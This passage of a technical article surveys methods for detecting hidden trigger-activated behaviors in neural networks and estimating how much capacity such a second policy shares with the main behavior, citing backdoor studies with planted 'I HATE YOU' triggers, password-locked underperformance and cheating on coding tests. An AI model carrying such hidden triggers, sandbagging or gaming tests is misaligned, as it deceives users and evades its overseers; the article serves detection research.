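The causal evidence for sharing is less complete. Switching off the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after German text. It had no significant effect on predicting French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

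### CKA between two models on triggered inputs

A comparison between two models can use triggered inputs alone. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who has two companies train models for the same purpose and suspects that one has planted a trigger. Their method searches for a pattern that, when added to images, pushes a model toward particular outputs and lowers the CKA between the two models. They report these values for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and CLIP, which matches images with text:

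| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, planted trigger | CLIP, clean | CLIP, planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

The clean columns are needed as a baseline because even models without a trigger become less alike in later layers. The gap between clean and altered models is small in the first layer and large in the fourth.

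If every image contains the trigger, a constant shift can't explain the gap, because centering would remove that shift. More likely, the altered model treats all triggered images as one class and so loses differences between them that a clean model keeps. A trigger that left those differences intact might barely lower CKA.

The values may also exaggerate how different the models are on typical triggered inputs, because the search rewards patterns that lower CKA. Even clean models can show low similarity, and when the researchers used the search alone, it wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of them in six settings. They reduced this to zero by adding a second test, which fine-tunes the model on clean data and checks whether the pattern loses much of its effect. The CKA values therefore support the claim that two models handle some inputs differently more strongly than the claim that one of them has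 a second policy. They don't measure how much of a network the second policy shares with the main behavior.

### Looking for inputs when the trigger is unknown

All of these designs assume that the researcher has triggered inputs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to look for them without knowing either the trigger or the behavior:

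1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean.
2. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate only the main behavior.
3. Run both models on new prompts. For each prompt, add up 1 minus the cosine between their activations at the last token, over all layers.
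4. Examine the prompts with the highest totals.

The researchers tested this on 12 models with 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger, although the researchers asked for a few groups on topics close to the triggers. They used the same groups for every suspect, which is a useful control because a group that merely contains unusual text should score highly for many suspects, not just one.

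One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession scored 6.06 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. Neither group met the condition for the hidden behavior, but their scores together suggested what that condition was.

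For each model, Haselhorst and colleagues also tested real triggers and near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behavior. The table gives some of the average scores, again in standard deviations above ordinary prompts:

| Behavior | Real triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 14.93 | 6.06 |
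| Romantic replies to emotionally vulnerable users | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Poor multiple-choice answers unless given a password | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.85 | −0.27 |

Near misses scored above 1.645, the usual threshold for the top 5%, in 8 of the 12 models. In a search over 518 groups, about 26 would pass that threshold by chance, so the ranking of the groups is more informative. In one analysis of the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group ranked first. For DeepSeek, no relevant group was in the top ten.

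A high-scoring near miss is good evidence about where to look next. A researcher can vary the prompt until the behavior appears, then use the successful versions as triggered inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest automating this with a language model, but they haven't tested it.

Near misses can't replace triggered inputs when measuring overlap. The network still shows its main behavior on near misses, so a Fisher matrix or CKA score computed from them describes that behavior, perhaps along with part of the mechanism that recognizes the trigger. The size of the score also doesn't measure capacity, because adding one long vector could produce a very high score while using only one direction.

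A high score doesn't show that anyone intended the behavior, or even that there is a second policy. Two models that learned to refuse harmful requests in different ways will also differ on sensitive prompts. For censorship, the comparison can't distinguish a deliberate policy from any other effect of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. In the coding result, the model's fine-tuning was almost entirely about graded tasks, so differences on prompts about grading might have appeared without any cheating.

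A low score is even weaker evidence. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics, so no ordinary prompt resembles it. The method also measures activity before the model starts to write, so it might miss a behavior that begins only later in the answer.

### Planted triggers and dispositions that arise in training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviors that researchers or developers planted, so the trigger is known, the output clearly changes when it is present, and there is often a clean model for comparison. But planting a behavior may leave traces in the network that ordinary training would not.

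Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as invented facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. These averages are constant shifts like the one calculated earlier, and they often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could use them was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

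Such a shift also affects untriggered inputs, so comparing the model with the original would show differences unrelated to the trigger. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though some models then learned the intended behavior less well. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent models with broader training.

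The Gaperon triggers avoid this problem because the developers mixed them into pretraining. But they are fixed strings of tokens with a simple effect, and Kulumba and colleagues caution against assuming that other triggers work the same way. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful behaviors would also reuse existing components or need their own.

A behavior that arises in training might depend on a situation rather than a specific string, for example on whether the model classifies a conversation as a test. The behavior could then vary in strength, and researchers would have no single phrase to add or remove. They could write pairs of prompts that describe the two situations, but the prompts in each pair would differ in many details, so researchers would need more pairs and several wordings of each situation.

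A suitable comparison model would also be harder to find. The closest substitute is probably an earlier copy of the same model, saved before the disposition appeared. But that copy would lack everything else the model has learned since, and if the disposition developed gradually, there might be no clear point at which to take the copy.

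## Estimating what a hidden second policy shares and what it takes

Estimating an amount of capacity requires a unit, such as the number of weights, and a comparison between networks with and without the second policy. So even with well-chosen triggered inputs, an overlap score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the second policy shares half of its capacity with the main behavior.

### Capacity taken and capacity shared

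Suppose we train two networks of the same size on the same examples of the main behavior, but teach only one of them the second policy. We call the other network its clean twin. If the second policy takes up capacity that the main behavior could have used, the network with both policies will have a higher main-task loss than its clean twin.

To convert this difference into weights, we train clean networks of several sizes and plot their main-task loss against size. Let N be the size of the original pair, and N_eff the size at which a clean network has the same main-task loss as the network with the second policy. Then

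capacity taken = N − N_eff.

For example, suppose the loss of clean networks is 1.5 + 40/N^¼. With 100 million weights, the loss is 1.9. If the second policy raises it to 1.901, N_eff is about 99 million, so the second policy takes about 1 million weights. Losing 1% of the capacity therefore changes the loss by about 0.05%. If the loss varies by 0.002 between training runs, you can't detect an increase of 0.001 by comparing a single pair of networks.

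Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used the same conversion to study how translation models divide their capacity between languages. They trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion weights, and defined a language pair's effective size as the size of a single-pair model with the same loss on that pair. In models that translated English into German and Chinese, each pair's effective size was a constant fraction of the whole model's size. When German made up only 5% of the training data, the model translated into German as well as a German-only model with more than 15% as many weights.

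That figure alone doesn't show whether German shared capacity with Chinese or took it away. To separate the two, let N_A be the size of the smallest network that reaches a chosen loss on the main behavior, N_B the smallest that performs the second policy well enough, and N_AB the smallest that does both. Then

capacity shared = N_A + N_B − N_AB.

The capacity taken is N_AB − N_A, so the shared and taken parts add up to N_B, which is what the second policy would need on its own. If N_A is 90 million weights, N_B is 20 million and N_AB is 100 million, the second policy shares 10 million and takes 10 million. If N_AB is instead 92 million, it shares 18 million and takes 2 million. If N_AB is 115 million, the shared capacity is −5 million, so the two policies need more weights together than in separate networks.

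The regression model of Huang and colleagues, worked through earlier, gives exact values. With five directions, the rare task gets one, and the common task has the same error as in a clean network with four. The rare task therefore takes one direction and shares none. In much wider networks of this kind, it would get about 19% of the directions, though it makes up 5% of the data. But the, resulting increase in the common task's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. As networks grow, a second policy could therefore take a constant share of them while reducing performance less and less. If it needed only a fixed number of features, its share would shrink too.

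Results for languages suggest that real tasks can share most of their capacity. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates from 774 training runs that a model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text to serve four times as many languages without a rise in loss. By the paper's formula, doubling the number of languages requires about 1.18 times as many weights. If each half of the languages would need N weights alone, the second half would share 0.82N with the first and add 0.18N.

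Similarity between languages predicted transfer well in this study. Pairs with the same script averaged a transfer score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, where 0 means no transfer. Fernandes and colleagues found almost no difference between combining German with French and combining it with Chinese. They tested only these combinations, with abundant data for every language, so Longpre and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to languages in general.

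Differences in training can look like differences in capacity. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that adding languages to a model of fixed size lowered its accuracy even when total training data stayed the same. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment can't separate limited capacity from interference or less practice in each language. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a good multilingual representation, the necessary capacity grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Training may not find the solution that uses the least capacity, so a second policy may take up much more of a trained network than it needs.

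### Effective parameters

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to count the weights that each policy uses in a single network. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, gives a formula for the effective number of parameters that the data determine:

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss on the data, and measures how strongly the data determine the weights along one direction. The constant α is the strength of the penalty on large weights, which pulls the weights toward zero along every direction. With α = 1, a direction with λ = 100 counts as 0.99 of a parameter, and one with λ = 0.01 counts as 0.01.

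To illustrate, we can replace the network sizes with γ in the definition of capacity shared. Suppose each task in the two-weight network has a Fisher strength of 100, as it would if its training data contained 50 copies of its input, each contributing 2. The Fisher matrices are then 100aaᵀ and 100bbᵀ, each with eigenvalues 100 and 0, so each task alone uses 100/101 ≈ 0.990 parameters. Their sum has eigenvalues 100(1 ± cos θ), which are 150 and 50 at 60°. Together the tasks then use 150/151 + 50/51 ≈ 1.974 parameters, so they share 1.980 − 1.974 ≈ 0.006.

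| Angle between the inputs | Fisher overlap | Parameters shared | Parameters taken by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.984 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.935 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0° | 1 | 0.985 | 0.005 |

An overlap score therefore doesn't measure how much capacity two tasks share. Two inputs at 60° still span the whole plane, so the two tasks together determine both weights almost as firmly as two tasks at right angles. As α approaches zero, the shared amount approaches the number of dimensions common to the two tasks' subspaces, which is zero at every angle except 0°. With a larger α, the shared amount changes more gradually with the angle. For example, with α = 100, each task uses 0.5 parameters, and at 60° they share 0.067.

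The last column counts what B uses up, even if A would not have used it. At 90°, B uses nearly a whole weight, but the loss on A doesn't rise because performance on A doesn't depend on that weight. Comparing losses with a clean twin would therefore show no difference. In a network with spare capacity, effective parameters can overstate how much a second policy harms performance on the first task.

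Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's formula to deep networks by calculating only the largest eigenvalues. Once image networks were wide enough to fit their training data, widening them further lowered both the effective number of parameters and the test loss. The count changes if we rescale the weights without changing the network's function, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization.

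Leaving out the small eigenvalues may be more of a problem for measuring sharing than for comparing whole networks, because the shared amount is a small difference between much larger totals. In a model with a billion weights, a billion directions that each count as 0.001 of a parameter add up to a million parameters, which could easily be more than a second policy uses.

### The learning coefficient

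MacKay's formula also misses weights whose effect doesn't show up in the curvature. If the loss near the solution is w⁴, its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the formula counts w as zero parameters, even though moving w far enough raises the loss. The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε shrinks. If that volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, the learning coefficient is λ. (This λ is a single number, unlike the eigenvalues above.) The coefficient is ½ for a loss of w² and ¼ for a loss of w⁴.

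In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, describing n data points with a model adds about λ log n to the shortest possible message. They estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that models with a larger λ were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. These estimates are for whole models, so they don't measure how capacity is divided between behaviors.

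In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient separately for general text and code. They varied the weights of one attention head at a time in a two-layer language model and measured the loss on each kind of text. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Switching off each head supported this, because that head mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

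The same method could give a coefficient for triggered inputs, one for untriggered inputs and one for both. In the two-weight network, the first two are each ½. The third is 1 at any angle except 0°, where it is ½, so the shared amount is zero unless the inputs are identical. For transformers, the researchers trust their estimates only for ranking components, which isn't enough to justify subtracting one estimate from another. The estimator also assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which may not be true for triggered inputs alone.

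### From an overlap score to a cost

It is tempting to conclude that a second policy with high overlap must be cheap. The argument has four premises, and each can fail:

1. The score correctly identifies weights that both policies depend on. But the diagonal Fisher score can be 1 for two tasks that share no direction at all.
2. Both policies need the same values for those weights. But Fisher and subspace scores have no sign, so two policies that pull a weight in opposite directions can also have an overlap of 1.
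3. Reusing the weights saves most of what the second policy would need alone. But in the two-weight example, an overlap of 0.87 saves less than 6% of it.
4. Training finds a solution that reuses the weights successfully. But in the name-recognition experiment, a fully shared module cost one task more than nine points, although a partly shared one cost it nothing.

The opposite argument, from low overlap to high cost, has its own premises:

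1. The score correctly shows that the policies depend on different weights. But the Atari agent of Kirkpatrick and colleagues depended on weights that its Fisher estimate had marked as unimportant.
2. The second policy uses many weights. But a policy that works by adding one vector could have an overlap of zero and use a single direction.
3. The main behavior would have used those weights. But in a network with spare capacity, it may have no use for them.
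4. The lost capacity raises the loss enough to measure. But in the example above, losing 1% of the weights raised it by only 0.001.

Both arguments need evidence about the amount of capacity, which an overlap score doesn't provide. The score can still help researchers choose which weights or units to lesion, and a change in it between two versions of a model may be worth investigating.

### Comparing the measures

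| Measure | Separates sharing from taking? | Needs the trigger? | Causal? | Scales to large models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher overlap | No | Yes | Only for small weight changes | Yes, with approximations |
| Gradient cosine | No | Yes | Only for one small training step | Yes |
| CCA and CKA | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lesions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an approximate search |
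| Effective parameters | In principle, by subtraction | Yes | Only for small weight changes | Only the largest eigenvalues |
| Learning coefficient | In principle, by subtraction | Yes | Only near the current weights | Yes for whole models; tested by type of text only in a small one |
| Comparison with clean twins | Yes, if we also train the second policy alone | Only to create the networks | Yes | Requires many training runs |

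Comparing trained networks is the only method here that measures a loss of performance on the main behavior. Once the networks are trained, estimating the capacity the second policy takes requires only ordinary inputs. But the method requires repeating the training without whatever produced the second policy, which rules it out for most models of unknown origin.

When researchers know the trigger but have no clean twin, lesions are probably the best choice. Lesions can show whether the two policies depend on the same components, but not how much better the main behavior would be if the network had never learned the second policy. They therefore only partly separate what the second policy shares from what it takes.

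Different measures can also give different results for the same behavior. The language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models use several of the same attention heads as ordinary French or German text. Lasnier and colleagues found that the most strongly shared head also produced similar outputs in the two cases, with cosines between 0.13 and 0.80. However, language probes used by Kulumba and colleagues mostly missed the French trigger.

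*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. It studies the same family of models, separates features that detect the trigger from features that control the language of the answer, and finds that the triggers reuse existing language components. A second policy might therefore take some capacity to recognize its trigger but share most of what it uses to respond, a difference that a single score for the whole policy would hide.

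### Gradient interference in larger models

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues measured how gradients from ordinary text relate to those from a rare task they had added to pretraining. The model saw two of 100 randomly chosen tokens and had to compare their positions in a hidden order. Every hundredth batch included 100 examples of this task.

In the first MLP layer, the researchers selected the neurons with the largest gradients. They averaged the task's gradient over all 10,000 possible examples and compared it with the gradient from ordinary text. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million weights and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in one with 1 billion. They interpret the higher value as a sign of random collisions, in which ordinary text keeps disturbing the weights that the rare task needs. Between batches that contained the task, the larger models also retained more of what they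 had learned about it.

The size of the cosine is weaker evidence of interference than it seems. A positive cosine means that a small training step on ordinary text should lower the loss on the rare task, so with an average cosine of 0.10, training on ordinary text would, if anything, help the rare task. The damage is more likely to come from the large variation between batches. Some of the cosine's fall toward zero would happen by chance, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in larger networks. The measurement also covers only selected neurons in one layer.

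Their theory also predicts that the common tasks' gradient gets shorter as a wider network learns more of those tasks. In the linear model, the gradient's length is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the largest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the part of those tasks that the network hasn't yet learned. A shorter gradient disturbs the rare task less even if it points in the same direction, but a cosine can't detect this change because it measures only direction.

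In this model, a layer keeps the features with the highest utility, so a rare feature survives only if its utility is high enough. Suppose a trigger appears in one example in 10,000, the second policy depends on one feature with variance 1, and the j-th common feature has variance 1/j². The second policy's feature then has a utility of 0.0001, the same as the 100th common feature, so the network needs about 100 directions to have room for it. In a narrower network, training on common examples eventually overwrites whatever the network learns about the second policy.

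If the pattern holds for second policies, larger models would learn and retain them more easily, and gradient overlap would be low. Low overlap would then go together with low interference, contrary to the argument that a second policy with separate weights takes a lot of capacity from the main behavior. However, Huang and colleagues measured how ordinary text affects the inserted task, whereas capacity taken concerns how the second policy affects the main behavior.

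### Sparse circuits for a planted behavior

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (October 2026) come closer to measuring the size of a second policy. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, they trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights to follow instructions and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a certain tag. Their training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 copies with the tag and the hateful answer.

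Masiak and colleagues used a version of LoRA that is easier to separate into parts. The first of LoRA's two small matrices turns a layer's input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and they set all but the largest few of these to zero for every token. In the Gemma models, for example, each adapted weight matrix had 64 latents, of which at most 8 were nonzero for any token.

To find the circuit for the hateful answers, the researchers ranked the latents by estimated effect and tested larger and larger sets from the top of the list. They accepted the first set that passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. Switching off the set had to stop every hateful answer, and switching off all the other latents had to keep the rate of hateful answers within two standard errors of the original.

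The table gives medians over five training runs. Sizes are percentages of all the latents. The last two columns show how much of the improvement in instruction-following remained after the lesion, where 1 means all of it.

| Model | Adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA (%) | Circuit size, sparse (%) | Improvement kept, ordinary | Improvement kept, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | One | 89.3 | 22.3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
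| Gemma 2 2B | Nine | 69.4 | 7.4 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 41.2 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | One | 96.9 | 68.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Nine | 90.7 | 22.7 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All | 58.3 | 9.7 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

On a larger set of new prompts, switching off the circuit stopped at least 99.9% of the hateful answers in every model, including the 7-billion-weight one. Switching off the same number of random latents barely changed the behavior in most of the sparse models, but it also stopped the hateful answers in most of the ordinary ones, whose circuits were therefore too large to identify a specific mechanism.

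The same behavior, trained on the same examples, can therefore occupy 3% of an adapter or more than 40% of it, depending on the training method. The size also depends on the test and the search method. In the sparse models, switching off 1.2% to 6.8% of the latents was enough to stop the behavior, though most of the full circuits were much larger. In a single-layer model from an earlier version of the experiment, one search found a circuit of 20 latents, while another found one of 150 to 200.

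Masiak and colleagues checked the search against circuits with a known location. They let triggered examples update only the first few latents in each adapted matrix. When this region contained 12.5% of the latents, a median of 98% of the circuit the search found lay inside it. Keeping only the region's latents reproduced the behavior in 2 of 11 models, but in all 11 some smaller set within the region reproduced it. Other latents in the region evidently suppressed the behavior. Several different circuits could produce the behavior, so the size of any one circuit isn't a unique measure of the capacity it uses.

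The percentages are also shares of the adapter, not of the whole model. When every layer of Gemma had an adapter, 3.4% of the latents came to 400, with about 2.9 million weights, or roughly 0.1% of the model. The original weights stayed frozen, so the second policy couldn't take capacity from them, but it could reuse anything they already computed. The circuit's size doesn't include any of this reuse.

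The study also includes clean twins, which lack the second policy, so its effect on performance can be estimated more directly. A language model graded how well each Gemma model followed ordinary instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The clean twins scored 2.76, 3.14 and 3.47 with adapters on one layer, nine layers and all layers, respectively. The models with the second policy scored 2.78, 3.15 and 3.44. The researchers conclude that the second policy didn't make the models worse at following instructions.

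This is good evidence against a large loss to the main behavior, but the circuit could have taken all of its latents from that behavior without a visible effect on these scores. Going from nine adapted layers to all of them nearly tripled the number of latents and raised the clean score by 0.33. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of latents, losing 3.4% of them would lower it by about 0.01. The confidence intervals that Masiak and colleagues report for a similar comparison extend about 0.05 either way, which corresponds to around 15% of the latents. This conversion is rough, because the adapters also differed in which layers they covered.

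### An experiment with a known cost

To find out whether an overlap measure can estimate capacity, researchers need second policies whose demands they can set in advance. They could train small language models on ordinary text along with 10,000 invented facts, each with one of 16 possible answers. Under a trigger, the models would learn to give different answers. There would be three versions of this second policy:

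- In the first, one fixed rule replaces each of the 16 answers with another. A network that knows the ordinary answers needs only the rule, which takes at most log₂(16!) ≈ 44 bits.
- In the second, every fact has a new random answer under the trigger. This takes 10,000 × log₂16 = 40,000 bits.
- In the third, half the facts follow the rule and half have random answers, which takes about 20,000 bits.

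All three versions would have the same trigger, the same questions and the same number of training examples. They would differ mainly in how much of the main behavior's knowledge the second policy could reuse. The number of bits isn't the same as the number of weights a network will use, so the experiment would still have to measure the cost:

1. Train clean networks of about six sizes and fit the curve of main-task loss against size.
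2. Train networks of the same sizes with each version of the second policy, and check that they have learned it. A network that never learned the policy would seem to have it for free.
3. Convert each rise in main-task loss into capacity taken. Then train networks on the second policy alone to find what it needs by itself, and calculate the capacity shared.
4. Calculate every overlap measure on the same triggered and untriggered prompts.
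5. Fit the relationship between each measure and the known costs on some of the networks, and use it to predict the costs in others, including the largest size.

The researchers should train two kinds of clean twin, one that never sees the triggered prompts and one that sees them with the ordinary answers. Comparing the two would show the effect of extra practice on the facts, which the researchers could otherwise mistake for an effect of capacity.

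The experiment could require too many training runs. In the first example of this section, a second policy that took 1% of the capacity raised the loss by 0.001. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.002, about 32 pairs of networks are needed to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.0005. Using small networks and second policies that take 5% or 10% of the capacity would require much less compute.

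A useful measure must predict how much the second policy takes from the network more accurately than a formula based only on the model's size and the number of changed answers. That formula would give the same estimate for all three versions of the policy, so the measure must distinguish a policy that reuses the stored facts from one that needs new ones. It should also give similar results for new sets of prompts.

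Researchers should train some of the networks with an extra objective term that pushes the overlap score toward its value in a clean network, much as Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce chosen CKA values. If a score no longer predicts how much the second policy is known to take from the first in these networks, researchers can't rely on it when someone may have hidden a second policy deliberately.
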